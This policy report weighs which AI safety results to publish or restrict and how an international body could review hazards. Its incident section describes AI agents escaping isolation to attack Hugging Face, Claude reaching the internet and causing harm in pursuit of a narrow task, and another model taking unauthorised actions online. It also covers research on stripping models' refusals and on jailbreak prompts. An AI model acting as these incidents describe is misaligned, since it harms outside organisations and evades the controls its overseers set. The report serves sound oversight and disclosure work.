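Keeping part of the test private is more reliable. Suppose an evaluator writes 1,000 questions, publishes 700 chosen at random and keeps 300 private. A model then scores 90% on the published questions and 80% on the private ones. Luck would almost never produce such a gap if the model were equally good at both, so it has probably trained on the published questions. The private score is also a better estimate of its ability. If the evaluator had kept only 20 questions private, a model that could answer 90% of such questions would still score 80% or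 lower on them more than one time in ten, so the same gap would be only weak evidence that the model had trained on the published questions.

A developer can defeat this check by generating thousands of practice questions that resemble the published ones. The model's score on the private questions also rises, and the gap shrinks, even if the model has not improved at anything outside the test. ISED therefore advises that evaluators must withhold a large proportion of the questions to reduce this risk substantially, though evaluators still disagree about how many. Impartial bodies such as the Network's members could hold the private questions. They would also have to prevent leaks during testing, because testing a model on a developer's servers sends every question to those servers.

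Evaluators should publish enough of each test for others to judge its quality, and keep the rest private. When they retire a test, they can publish all of it.

### Safety methods that make models more powerful

Publishing a safety method openly can protect the users of every model and let other researchers find its faults. Publication also appears to be the main way AI companies learn from each other. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that legal and social obstacles make it hard for competitors to exchange details privately. Researchers at AI companies told her they study rivals' papers and risk reports to learn about alignment training and monitoring, but find too little practical detail in them.

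The main objection to open sharing is capability spillover, in which research meant to make AI safer also makes it more powerful. Training on human feedback is the best-known case. People compare pairs of a model's answers, and a separate "reward model" learns to predict which answers they prefer. The developer then trains the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, several of whom worked on AI safety, developed the technique for goals that are hard to write as a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), they used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

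OpenAI later used the same approach on its language model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The models trained this way also invented facts less often. In November 2022, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which it had trained similarly, and competitors rushed to build their own chatbots.

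Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), arguing that later safety research needed it as a foundation and that it had only a modest effect on the pace of AI, because companies would soon have found another way to make their models useful. His critics think that ChatGPT's success brought forward much investment. The disagreement depends on how long companies would have taken to find an alternative, which nobody can measure now. The case still shows that a safety method can have large commercial effects that its inventors did not intend.

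In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for the same overlap in safety tests. They combined dozens of models' scores on general tests into a single measure of capability, then calculated how closely each safety test correlated with it. Two popular tests, one of truthfulness and one of moral judgement, had correlations of around 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. Resistance to jailbreaks was much less closely related to capability. On a test of hazardous knowledge, more capable models did worse because they knew more dangerous information. A developer could therefore report progress on some safety tests just by building a more powerful model.

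These correlations compare whole models, so they do not measure how much capability a particular safety method adds. Later work has found examples at both extremes. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that many attacks on OpenAI's reasoning models failed more often when the models spent longer working out an answer. Better reasoning, a general capability, can therefore also strengthen safeguards. By contrast, in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts related to biological threats from a model's training data. The resulting models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing knowledge, and the team saw no change in unrelated skills. Publishing that method helps competitors make their models safer and gives them almost no other advantage.

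Before publishing a safety method, researchers can measure how much it also improves general capabilities by training two copies of a model, one with the method and one without, and comparing them on general tests. If the copies perform about equally, the method should be open. If the method adds a lot of capability, reviewers have to weigh that gain against the protection the method would give users, and their decision will depend on how soon others would discover the method. Researchers should still publish by default, because a safety method that one company keeps to itself doesn't protect the users of other companies' models.

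### Research on how models work inside

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal calculations to explain its behaviour. Sharing their results openly lets others check these explanations, which are easy to get wrong, and might eventually let inspectors detect dangerous behaviour that tests miss.

Interpretability research can also help people build better models. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used small tests based on earlier interpretability findings to design a faster kind of language model. Such research can also weaken safeguards. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that a simple internal feature governed whether 13 openly available models refused harmful requests, and that anyone with the weights could use this knowledge to stop the refusals. This added little danger, because people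 could already remove such safeguards by retraining a model, and it showed developers how fragile their safeguards were.

Both harms have occurred, but neither example suggests that they usually outweigh the benefits. Interpretability research should be open unless a finding would defeat a safeguard that people depend on and its developer can still fix.

### Trained models

Most research models are small and no more dangerous than many that are already public, and other teams need them to repeat an experiment exactly. They include small models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that others can practise detecting the fault.

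It is harder to decide whether a leading model's weights should be open. Releasing them would let outsiders study the model without the developer's permission, but the release would be permanent. A model that an evaluator has retrained may be even more dangerous to release. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI trained versions of them to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and hacking. METR reviewed the methods and made recommendations. OpenAI published its finding that even these versions were less capable than its best closed model of the time, but it did not release the versions themselves. This let the public learn how large the risk was without giving anyone a model already trained to be dangerous.

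When their evaluators retrain models for tests, international bodies can release the ordinary research models openly. They should decide case by case whether to release leading models, after testing what a malicious user could do with them.

### Incident reports

AI models broke into real computer systems several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay isolated attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed incidents of its own in unusual detail.

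On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents that it had found by scanning about 141,000 records of its models' activity. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) added a fourth in September. All four happened during tests of hacking ability from the same outside supplier. Anthropic had told its model Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

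Anthropic had missed the fourth incident in July because its search left out some records. Its staff found those records in August while collecting material for METR, which had agreed to investigate. The company then searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no further cases as serious as the first four. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed poor security and two faults in the models: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

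Outsiders could check some of Anthropic's account. Anthropic said it had notified the organisations that its models had entered, and those organisations could compare the account with their own records. Readers could also compare Anthropic's successive reports. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, an article on an Italian website, notes that the September document did not name the test supplier but that the July report had pointed to a company called Irregular. The public could not search the 481 million records or find out how often Claude overlooked a problem when it reviewed them. The agreement with METR partly fills this gap by giving the investigators access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents. Preparing for that investigation had already led Anthropic to correct the count from three to four.

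Even full records can mislead, so investigators should publish how they confirmed that their records were genuine. METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face and found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Cotra, writing as a member of METR, says the team published an appendix on its methods but not its code or the instructions it gave to AI models. She thinks a careful reader can still interpret the incident about as well as she can.

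Critics of openness could object that attackers can use incident reports to find weak systems, but whoever reports an incident can wait until the victims have fixed theirs. Critics could also object that companies will stop looking for incidents if each one brings bad publicity. This is plausible, since Anthropic disclosed its incidents by choice. A legal duty to report would reduce the advantage of keeping quiet, although it could not make a company search thoroughly. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the British Parliament's science committee, asked the government what reporting requirements existed and whether they were adequate (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)).

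A government body can also publish its own mistakes. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Incident reports should be public once the victims are safe, without details that would let someone repeat the attack.

### How far AI speeds up AI research

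If AI models are helping to build their successors faster, governments have less time to test each new model and respond. Governments therefore have a strong interest in measurements of this speed, most of which depend on AI companies' internal data.

From August to October 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up model development at Anthropic. It took no payment, conducted about 15 interviews with staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing and AI use. Its best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with considerable uncertainty.

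According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it said the redacted evidence could accelerate other AI developers. The redactions included intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts (Bot Mutiny).

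Readers could still see how uncertain the published part was. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. But METR also relied on unpublished evidence, so outsiders could not judge whether it justified an estimate near 2.

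Selective publication can also change the impression a report gives. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version that METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the speedup might plausibly exceed 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

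Researchers can check some of this by testing models that anyone can use. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) did so for METR two weeks after the Anthropic assessment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* reports that the skills needed for AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Such tests cannot cover a model that a company uses internally but has not released, which may be the one that speeds up its research most.

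Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible, because AI companies do learn from what their rivals publish. But the company also profits from keeping its methods secret, and it alone decided what to remove. METR (2025) judged that Anthropic's cuts to an earlier report on the risk of sabotage were justified on balance. But in its November assessment, METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

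A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for METR's full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

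Anthropic was more open about its incidents than about its research speed, even though the incidents were embarrassing. A competitor would learn little about how to build a better model from an account of a failed test, but might learn a lot from an account of what speeds up research. Developers should publish their estimates of research speed with uncertainty ranges, definitions and a list of what is missing. They have a reasonable case for withholding the techniques behind the speed-up, but someone outside the company should check each redaction. The redactions should also expire, because techniques that would help a rival today may be common knowledge in a year or two.

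### Provisional verdicts

The table applies to typical results of each kind. The special risks of sharing between rival states could change some of the answers.

| Kind of result | Benefit of openness | Harm feared | Evidence for the harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods and statistics | Others can repeat and interpret the test | Shows how to draw out a dangerous skill | Mostly reasoning | Open, except for instructions and tools that draw out dangerous skills |
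| Test questions on weapons or cyberattack | Outsiders can check claims of safety | Answers serve as a manual | Few known cases, but very large possible damage | Withhold; publish scores and how the test was built |
| Findings on how safeguards fail | Warns users and other developers | Attackers reuse the method | Good: attacks can work across models | Open in general terms; working attacks to developers first |
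| Ordinary test sets | Others can judge and reuse the test | Models train on the questions | Good, but the effect varies by model | Publish a sample and hold back a large part |
| Training methods that make models safer | Protects users of every model | Capability spillover | One major historical case; varies by method | Open by default, after measuring spillover |
| Research on how models work inside | Others can check explanations | Better rival models; weaker safeguards | A few real but limited examples | Open, with rare exceptions |
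| Trained models | Exact repetition and independent study | Misuse that nobody can reverse | Strong that release is permanent; danger varies by model | Open for ordinary research models; closed for those retrained to be dangerous |
| Incident reports | Others can look for the same fault | Exposes victims; discourages searching | Plausible, but largely avoidable | Open once the victims are safe |
| Measurements of AI research speed | Governments learn how much time they have | Helps rivals go faster | Credible, but outsiders cannot check it | Publish estimates and ranges; let outsiders review redactions |

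## Who should receive the results that are not published?

The developer of an affected model should usually receive the full details of a restricted result, because the developer can fix the fault. Most other recipients can protect people with much less detail. A health ministry, for example, needs to know that a chatbot's safeguards have failed, but not which prompts defeat them. Rival governments are the most disputed recipients, because they share many of the risks but could use what they learn to catch up or attack.

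### Developers

Suppose an institute finds 50 prompts that make a model ignore its safeguards. The developer can use them to repair the underlying weakness, or just train the model to refuse those 50 prompts. The institute can check which happened by giving the developer 40 of the prompts and testing the repaired model on the other 10. If the model refuses the 40 but still complies with most of the 10, the repair was superficial. The institute should hand over the last 10 after the retest, in case they reveal a separate fault.

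A developer may also delay the repair or press the institute to keep quiet. An agreed publication date helps with both problems. But an institute that relies on the developer's goodwill for access to unreleased models has a reason not to insist on the date. A legal right to test the models would put it in a stronger position.

Other developers need a warning if the same attack works on their models. But they also compete with the affected company, and could use the details to embarrass it or copy a useful technique. The institute can avoid most of this risk by running the attack on every company's model itself and giving each company only its own results. That takes time and needs the companies' cooperation, so in an emergency the institute may have to send the attack to all of them at once.

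### Member governments

A government that learns of a dangerous fault can suspend a model's use in public services, warn banks and power companies, and consider whether the law needs to change. The Network's ten members are the obvious candidates to receive unpublished results, but every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each government had, to use an invented figure, a 5% chance of leaking a result, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be 14% with three recipients and 40% with ten.

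A government could also exploit a weakness instead of helping to repair it. Members could promise to use shared results only for defence, but nobody could reliably check that they did. Limiting the detail offers better protection. All ten members could receive a description of the affected systems, the severity of the fault and how to reduce the danger. Only institutes that intended to repeat the test would receive the working attack, and they would agree not to pass it on without the finder's consent. Intelligence services already apply a similar rule to the secrets they exchange.

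### Four risks of cooperating with a rival

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) sets out four risks for a government that works with a rival on safety research. The work could advance AI everywhere, including its dangerous abilities. It could strengthen the rival's AI relative to the government's own. It could expose other national secrets, such as details of the computer networks a country depends on. It could also give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret means of access) in software both sides use.

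They considered these risks in four areas of research. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. Protocols are agreed procedures and standards. Infrastructure covers the computers and software that safety researchers use, and evaluations are tests of AI systems.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Advances the rival's AI | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage |
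|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely, unless a check uncovers something new about a model | Avoidable if checks cover only facts both sides know | Possible: inspectors may learn about hardware and security | Possible: a backdoor could let a state fake compliance |
| Protocols | Unlikely: they mostly record existing knowledge | Minimal where both sides share the knowledge | Avoidable by leaving out sensitive subjects | No direct route, though states may bend standards in their own favour |
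| Infrastructure | Possible: the same tools can help build stronger AI | Possible, but easier to notice on a shared system | Depends on whether it builds on national systems | Considerable: misuse of computers, or backdoors |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect: developers may chase a high score | Possible: methods for getting the best from a model are reusable | High for hacking, low for subjects such as bias | Low for shared questions, higher for joint tests on real models |

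Bucknall and colleagues concluded that verification and protocols are the easier areas for cooperation. Two governments can agree on how to report an incident without access to each other's models. Evaluations are harder because a good tester must find ways to get the best performance from a model, and developers can use those methods too. Asking a model to "think step by step" was once a useful trick for testers, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. A test of a dangerous skill also lets a rival that wants the skill measure its progress.

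The paper's case for verification is weaker than its case for protocols, because it depends on precautions that governments would have to negotiate. Governments could limit inspectors to checking agreed facts, and engineers could develop the software in public and pay outsiders to find backdoors. These precautions are sensible, but devices that verify how a country uses its AI chips are at an early stage, and designing them may require knowledge of hardware that neither side wants to reveal. The paper also compares risks without measuring benefits, even though a protocol that is very safe to share would be of little use if it only repeated what everyone already does.

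### What the United States and the Soviet Union shared

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

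In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure an underground nuclear explosion at its test site. This helped them agree on how to check compliance with a treaty that limited the size of such tests. Under the later Open Skies Treaty, countries could fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, so each side knew in advance how much the other could see. Both the United States and Russia have since left that treaty, which shows that even a carefully designed exchange can end when relations worsen.

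The weapon locks are a good precedent for only some AI safety methods. A lock does not make a bomb more powerful, and removing texts about biological threats from a model's training data also seems to leave its other skills unchanged. But training on human feedback made models both safer and much more useful, so a government that shared such a method with a rival would also be helping the rival build a better product.

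### The dispute over copied models

The main American objection to sharing with China concerns distillation, which means training a model, usually a smaller one, on answers collected from a powerful one. In one Chinese project, researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model from Alibaba. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, found that the practice had spread from universities into industry. Distillation is legal and common elsewhere, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use to build competing models.

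On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The agencies said the companies hid their requests by sending them through many routes and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

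China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. According to the state newspaper article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), the commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. In an earlier statement about Moonshot's Kimi K3, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but argued that the practice was widespread in both countries. The prevalence of distillation does not answer the American complaint about unauthorised access.

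The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering and data. The documents show that Chinese researchers distil American models, but they cannot show how far Chinese AI would have come without distillation.

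An American official could also object to sharing on military grounds. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that Chinese military researchers had trained systems on answers from OpenAI and Anthropic models. The official could reasonably expect those researchers' institutions to study any test method that the United States shared.

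But distillation requires many of a model's answers, and a safety warning need not contain any. The accusations are therefore a strong reason not to give China full test logs or access to unreleased American models, but a weak reason to withhold a warning that a type of safeguard has failed. Americans also use Chinese models, including Kimi K3, so better safeguards in China would protect some Americans. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials say that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. Beijing would presumably hope to learn the same about the United States, so both sides have another reason to agree in advance on what each will disclose.

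### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to resume talks on AI safety. When American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, the regulators said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitment.

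In September the United States and China held what a Chinese spokesperson called the first AI dialogue under their trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, and that the negotiators did not discuss chip export controls. At the end of President Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert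 (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Although this exchange concerns testing, it seems compatible with the judgement that evaluations are a harder area for rivals. Advice on how to run a test is closer to what Bucknall and colleagues call a protocol, and neither government has publicly offered test questions, logs or access to its companies' models. The incident channel also fits their ranking, since they list common standards for reporting incidents among the protocols. The ranking has been less accurate on verification so far, because the AI commitments announced in September did not include it. These are promises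 made over a few months, so they are only a weak test of the ranking.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US government had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. By early December, no one had publicly reported that the separate AI session due in November had taken place. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

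The United States and China also differ on whether other countries should have a say. Trump told the Shenzhen meeting that he opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). China's foreign ministry had said in September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

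### Countries that use AI but do not build it

A channel between Washington and Beijing does not help a hospital in Nairobi that uses an American model or a bank in Jakarta that uses a Chinese one. The Kenyan and Indonesian governments cannot repair these models, but they can tell people to stop using them, install an update or watch for a particular kind of fraud. They have a strong claim to a warning because their citizens bear part of the risk and had no say in creating it.

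Nuclear safety offers a precedent. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others if an accident on its territory could spread dangerous radiation to them. The country must tell them what happened, when and where, and give them information that helps limit the harm. Countries without a nuclear industry are entitled to this notice too. An AI convention would need a different trigger, because a faulty model can cause harm wherever people use it, even far from its developer.

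Developers might object that some governments cannot keep a secret. With nearly 200 recipients, a leak would be close to certain even if each government were careful. A warning should therefore leave out anything that would be dangerous in public. It can still name the affected product, describe the harm and explain how to reduce it. If the product's name alone would lead attackers to the fault, the developer should have a short period to repair it before the warning goes out. Governments inside the Network should not use that period to protect only themselves.

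Officials in countries outside the leading group may be the first to see a fault that appears only in a local language, and they will have more reason to report it if they can count on receiving warnings in return. Governments made a similar agreement to share flu viruses in return for access to vaccines. Some countries would also need money and staff trained to understand technical notices before they could act on the warnings.

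### Independent researchers

Independent researchers can check whether a government or company has drawn the right conclusion from evidence the public cannot see. They can also test a fix without a commercial interest in its success. But they may keep files on poorly protected computers, and they have a reason to publish too much because a striking result can advance their careers.

An institute can reduce these risks by letting researchers analyze the files on its own secure computers and take away only the statistics. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations of a related method that keeps test data private during an evaluation. If it proves reliable, two governments could also use it to test a model without showing each other their questions.

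The institute should choose researchers for their skill and their record of protecting data, and publish its reasons for refusing people. It may need to check their drafts for dangerous details, but it should not be able to block criticism of itself or of a developer. A fixed deadline for the check would prevent it from suppressing an awkward paper by delaying it. Restricting access by nationality would be simpler, but it would exclude many capable researchers. Chinese scientists have been American scientists' most frequent foreign coauthors since 2017.

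### Legal limits on sharing

Export law can make it harder to share a result with selected people than to publish it, as the plan for the bird flu papers showed. Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export. Researchers may also have to check their partners against sanctions lists. China also restricts exports of some AI technology, so an exchange between China and the United States could need permission from both governments. Members of an intergovernmental body could reduce delays in an emergency by licensing named institutes in advance to exchange defined kinds of results.

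Classification limits a result to people with a security clearance, and governments usually need an agreement on how to protect it before they can share it. This suits a small group of allies, but it can exclude the engineers who have to repair the model, since many of them are foreign citizens. Officials can sometimes avoid the problem by writing an unclassified version with enough detail for a repair.

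Freedom-of-information laws can force an agency to release results it wants to restrict. US law exempts classified information and trade secrets that companies supply, but an unclassified finding from an agency's own test might qualify for neither exemption. Britain has exemptions for national security and for confidential information from other states, although officials often have to weigh them against the public interest. If ten governments hold the same document, someone whose request fails in one country can try another. Members could pass an exemption limited to the details of a working attack, because a broader one would let officials hide findings that were merely embarrassing.

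Trade-secret law limits what governments may do with information from developers. A US official who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can face prosecution. If a company's contract allows only the American institute to see its unreleased model, the institute may be unable to tell Japan or Kenya what it found. Future contracts should name the foreign institutes that may receive results, and should always allow warnings about serious dangers.

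Competition law restricts what rival companies may tell each other or agree to do. In 2014, US authorities said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to break it. Reports of faulty safeguards are similar enough that the same reasoning probably applies. Companies take a much greater legal risk if they discuss prices or agree to delay their products, even for safety reasons. A public institute can lower the legal risk of sharing reports by collecting them and removing commercial details before it passes them on.

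Governments can legally protect a treaty organisation's files, as they did for the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Network has no such treaty, so its members' institutes hold its documents under national law. Even with a treaty, any copy that a member kept in its own country could fall under that country's rules.

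## How should an international body review results for hazards?

An intergovernmental AI safety body should let researchers publish most results after a quick check, and send the few that look dangerous to a small panel that votes within a fixed time. The Network has not announced such a panel. The procedure below draws on the experience of biologists and AI companies and on a simple theory of group decisions. Its numbers, such as the deadlines, are suggestions that a body would have to adjust after trying them.

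1. Researchers who propose a project state whether it could produce a dangerous result, and the body's staff check the answer.
2. Staff check again when the results are ready.
3. If either check raises a concern, a panel of nine examines the result against a fixed list of questions.
4. The panel votes on who may receive each part of the result.
5. It has 30 days to decide, and a smaller group can act within three days in an emergency.
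6. The researchers or a member government can appeal once, to different people.
7. Every restriction has an expiry date.
8. The body publishes a log of its decisions that leaves out the dangerous content.

### Checking the proposal and the finished result

Reviewers have more choices when they check research early, as the American reviews of flu research showed. The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) also recommended early review. The Partnership, a non-profit coalition that includes large technology companies, expected that journals would rarely need to withhold a paper if research teams dealt with the risks beforehand.

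Researchers want to know the publication rules before they accept a grant. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) lists questions from applicants to a £15 million fund for AI safety research. One applicant asked whether publications would need any approval, since several funders seemed to be involved. An intergovernmental body should answer that question in its call for proposals.

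The first check can be a one-page form with questions on whether the project will test a dangerous skill, look for ways around safeguards, train a model to misbehave, or use confidential material. If every answer is no and a staff member agrees, the project needs no further review until its results are ready.

This depends on honest answers, but researchers have a reason to play down a risk that could delay their work. In American biology, too few projects reached the special reviewers. The Partnership on AI therefore advised against judging a paper only by its authors' account of the risks, and urged research leaders to praise people who point out problems. The body should also audit some of the forms. Suppose researchers answer no on 190 forms in a year and five of those answers are wrong. If auditors recognise every wrong answer they read, checking a random tenth of the forms gives them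 a 41% chance of finding at least one. Checking a quarter, the most that the 2026 US policy on biology allows, raises the chance to 77%.

The second check is for unexpected results. If the results match the form, staff should clear them within five working days. A researcher who discovers something dangerous partway through should stop and report it within 24 hours, as the American policy requires in biology. The body should promise that no one will lose their grant for an honest report.

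### What the panel should ask

The panel should divide a result into its parts, such as the finding, the method and the data, and ask about each:

- What could someone do with this that they could not do with what is already public?
- How much skill, money and computing power would they need?
- Who can repair the weakness, how quickly, and will the repair reach everyone?
- How soon would others probably find the same thing?
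- What would researchers, users and poorer countries lose if the body withheld it?
- Would the panel decide the same way if the result embarrassed a different company or government?

The Partnership on AI recommended focusing on the extra ability a paper provides, because otherwise reviewers repeat the same general fears about every paper in a field. It also asked authors to report the computing power they used, which helps reviewers estimate who could copy the work. The answers give the panel rough values for the loss model described earlier. Where the best choice depends on unknown numbers, the panel should prefer a short restriction, because it can lift a restriction but cannot recall a published result.

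OpenAI tried to gather this kind of evidence in 2019 by releasing its text generator GPT-2 in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company released a version with 124 million weights in February, larger versions in May and August, and the full model with 1.5 billion weights in November. Meanwhile, OpenAI watched public forums for signs of misuse and made agreements with four research organisations, which studied questions such as how extremists might use the model and how easily its text deceived people.

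OpenAI found people discussing misuse of the model but no significant steps towards it. It thought press coverage had prompted much of the discussion. But it could not see what skilled criminals or governments did in private, and it knew that several governments had experimented with the model. The evidence was therefore reassuring about amateurs but was little help in judging the risk from anyone more capable.

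Later developers did not always manage to keep the stages of release separate. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. OpenAI now vets organisations that want to use its models for sensitive biology, and applicants must describe their organisation and what they plan to do (OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*).

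OpenAI chose its own early testers in 2019. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of large AI models, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose them instead. Testers would have less reason to fear losing access if they reported something unflattering. An international panel could choose testers for models that its members plan to release in stages.

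### Who should sit on the panel

The bird flu reviews drew heavily on flu researchers, whose own work the decisions could affect. The Partnership on AI wanted a separate panel of experts from several disciplines, because judging whether a paper is correct takes different expertise from judging what harm it could do.

A panel of nine could include four people who build or test AI models, two security specialists, two people from the field at risk, such as public health or banking, and a lawyer. The two from the field at risk would change with each case. No country should have more than two seats, and at least three seats should go to countries that use advanced AI but do not develop it. Developers would explain the technical facts and leave before the vote. The body should publish the members' names and financial interests. Publishing these may expose members to lobbying or spying, but outsiders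 cannot spot a conflict of interest among anonymous reviewers.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten governments each hold a copy of a harmful result, and any one of them may release it. All ten mean well, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that release would do more good than harm. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that none errs is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that the result is released is about 65%.

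Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem the unilateralist's curse. If N people can each act alone and each has a probability p of wrongly favouring action, the chance that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

In their model, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. The person who acts tends to be the one with the largest favourable error, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single person would wrongly act 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person acts is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

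A student in Munich who had copied GPT-2 planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published theirs, so the public got a copy of the model anyway.

Giving every member a veto can lead the body to withhold harmless results. If each of ten governments independently has a 90% chance of approving a harmless result, all ten will approve it only 35% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

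A majority vote greatly reduces both errors, because one mistaken member can no longer decide the outcome. The table shows how often a ten-member body would release a result under different rules. Each member is wrong 10% of the time in the easy case and 30% in the hard case.

| Votes needed for release | Easy case: harmful result released | Easy case: harmless result released | Hard case: harmful result released | Hard case: harmless result released |
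|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 10 | 65% | Almost 100% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 6 of 10 | 0.01% | 99.8% | 5% | 85% |
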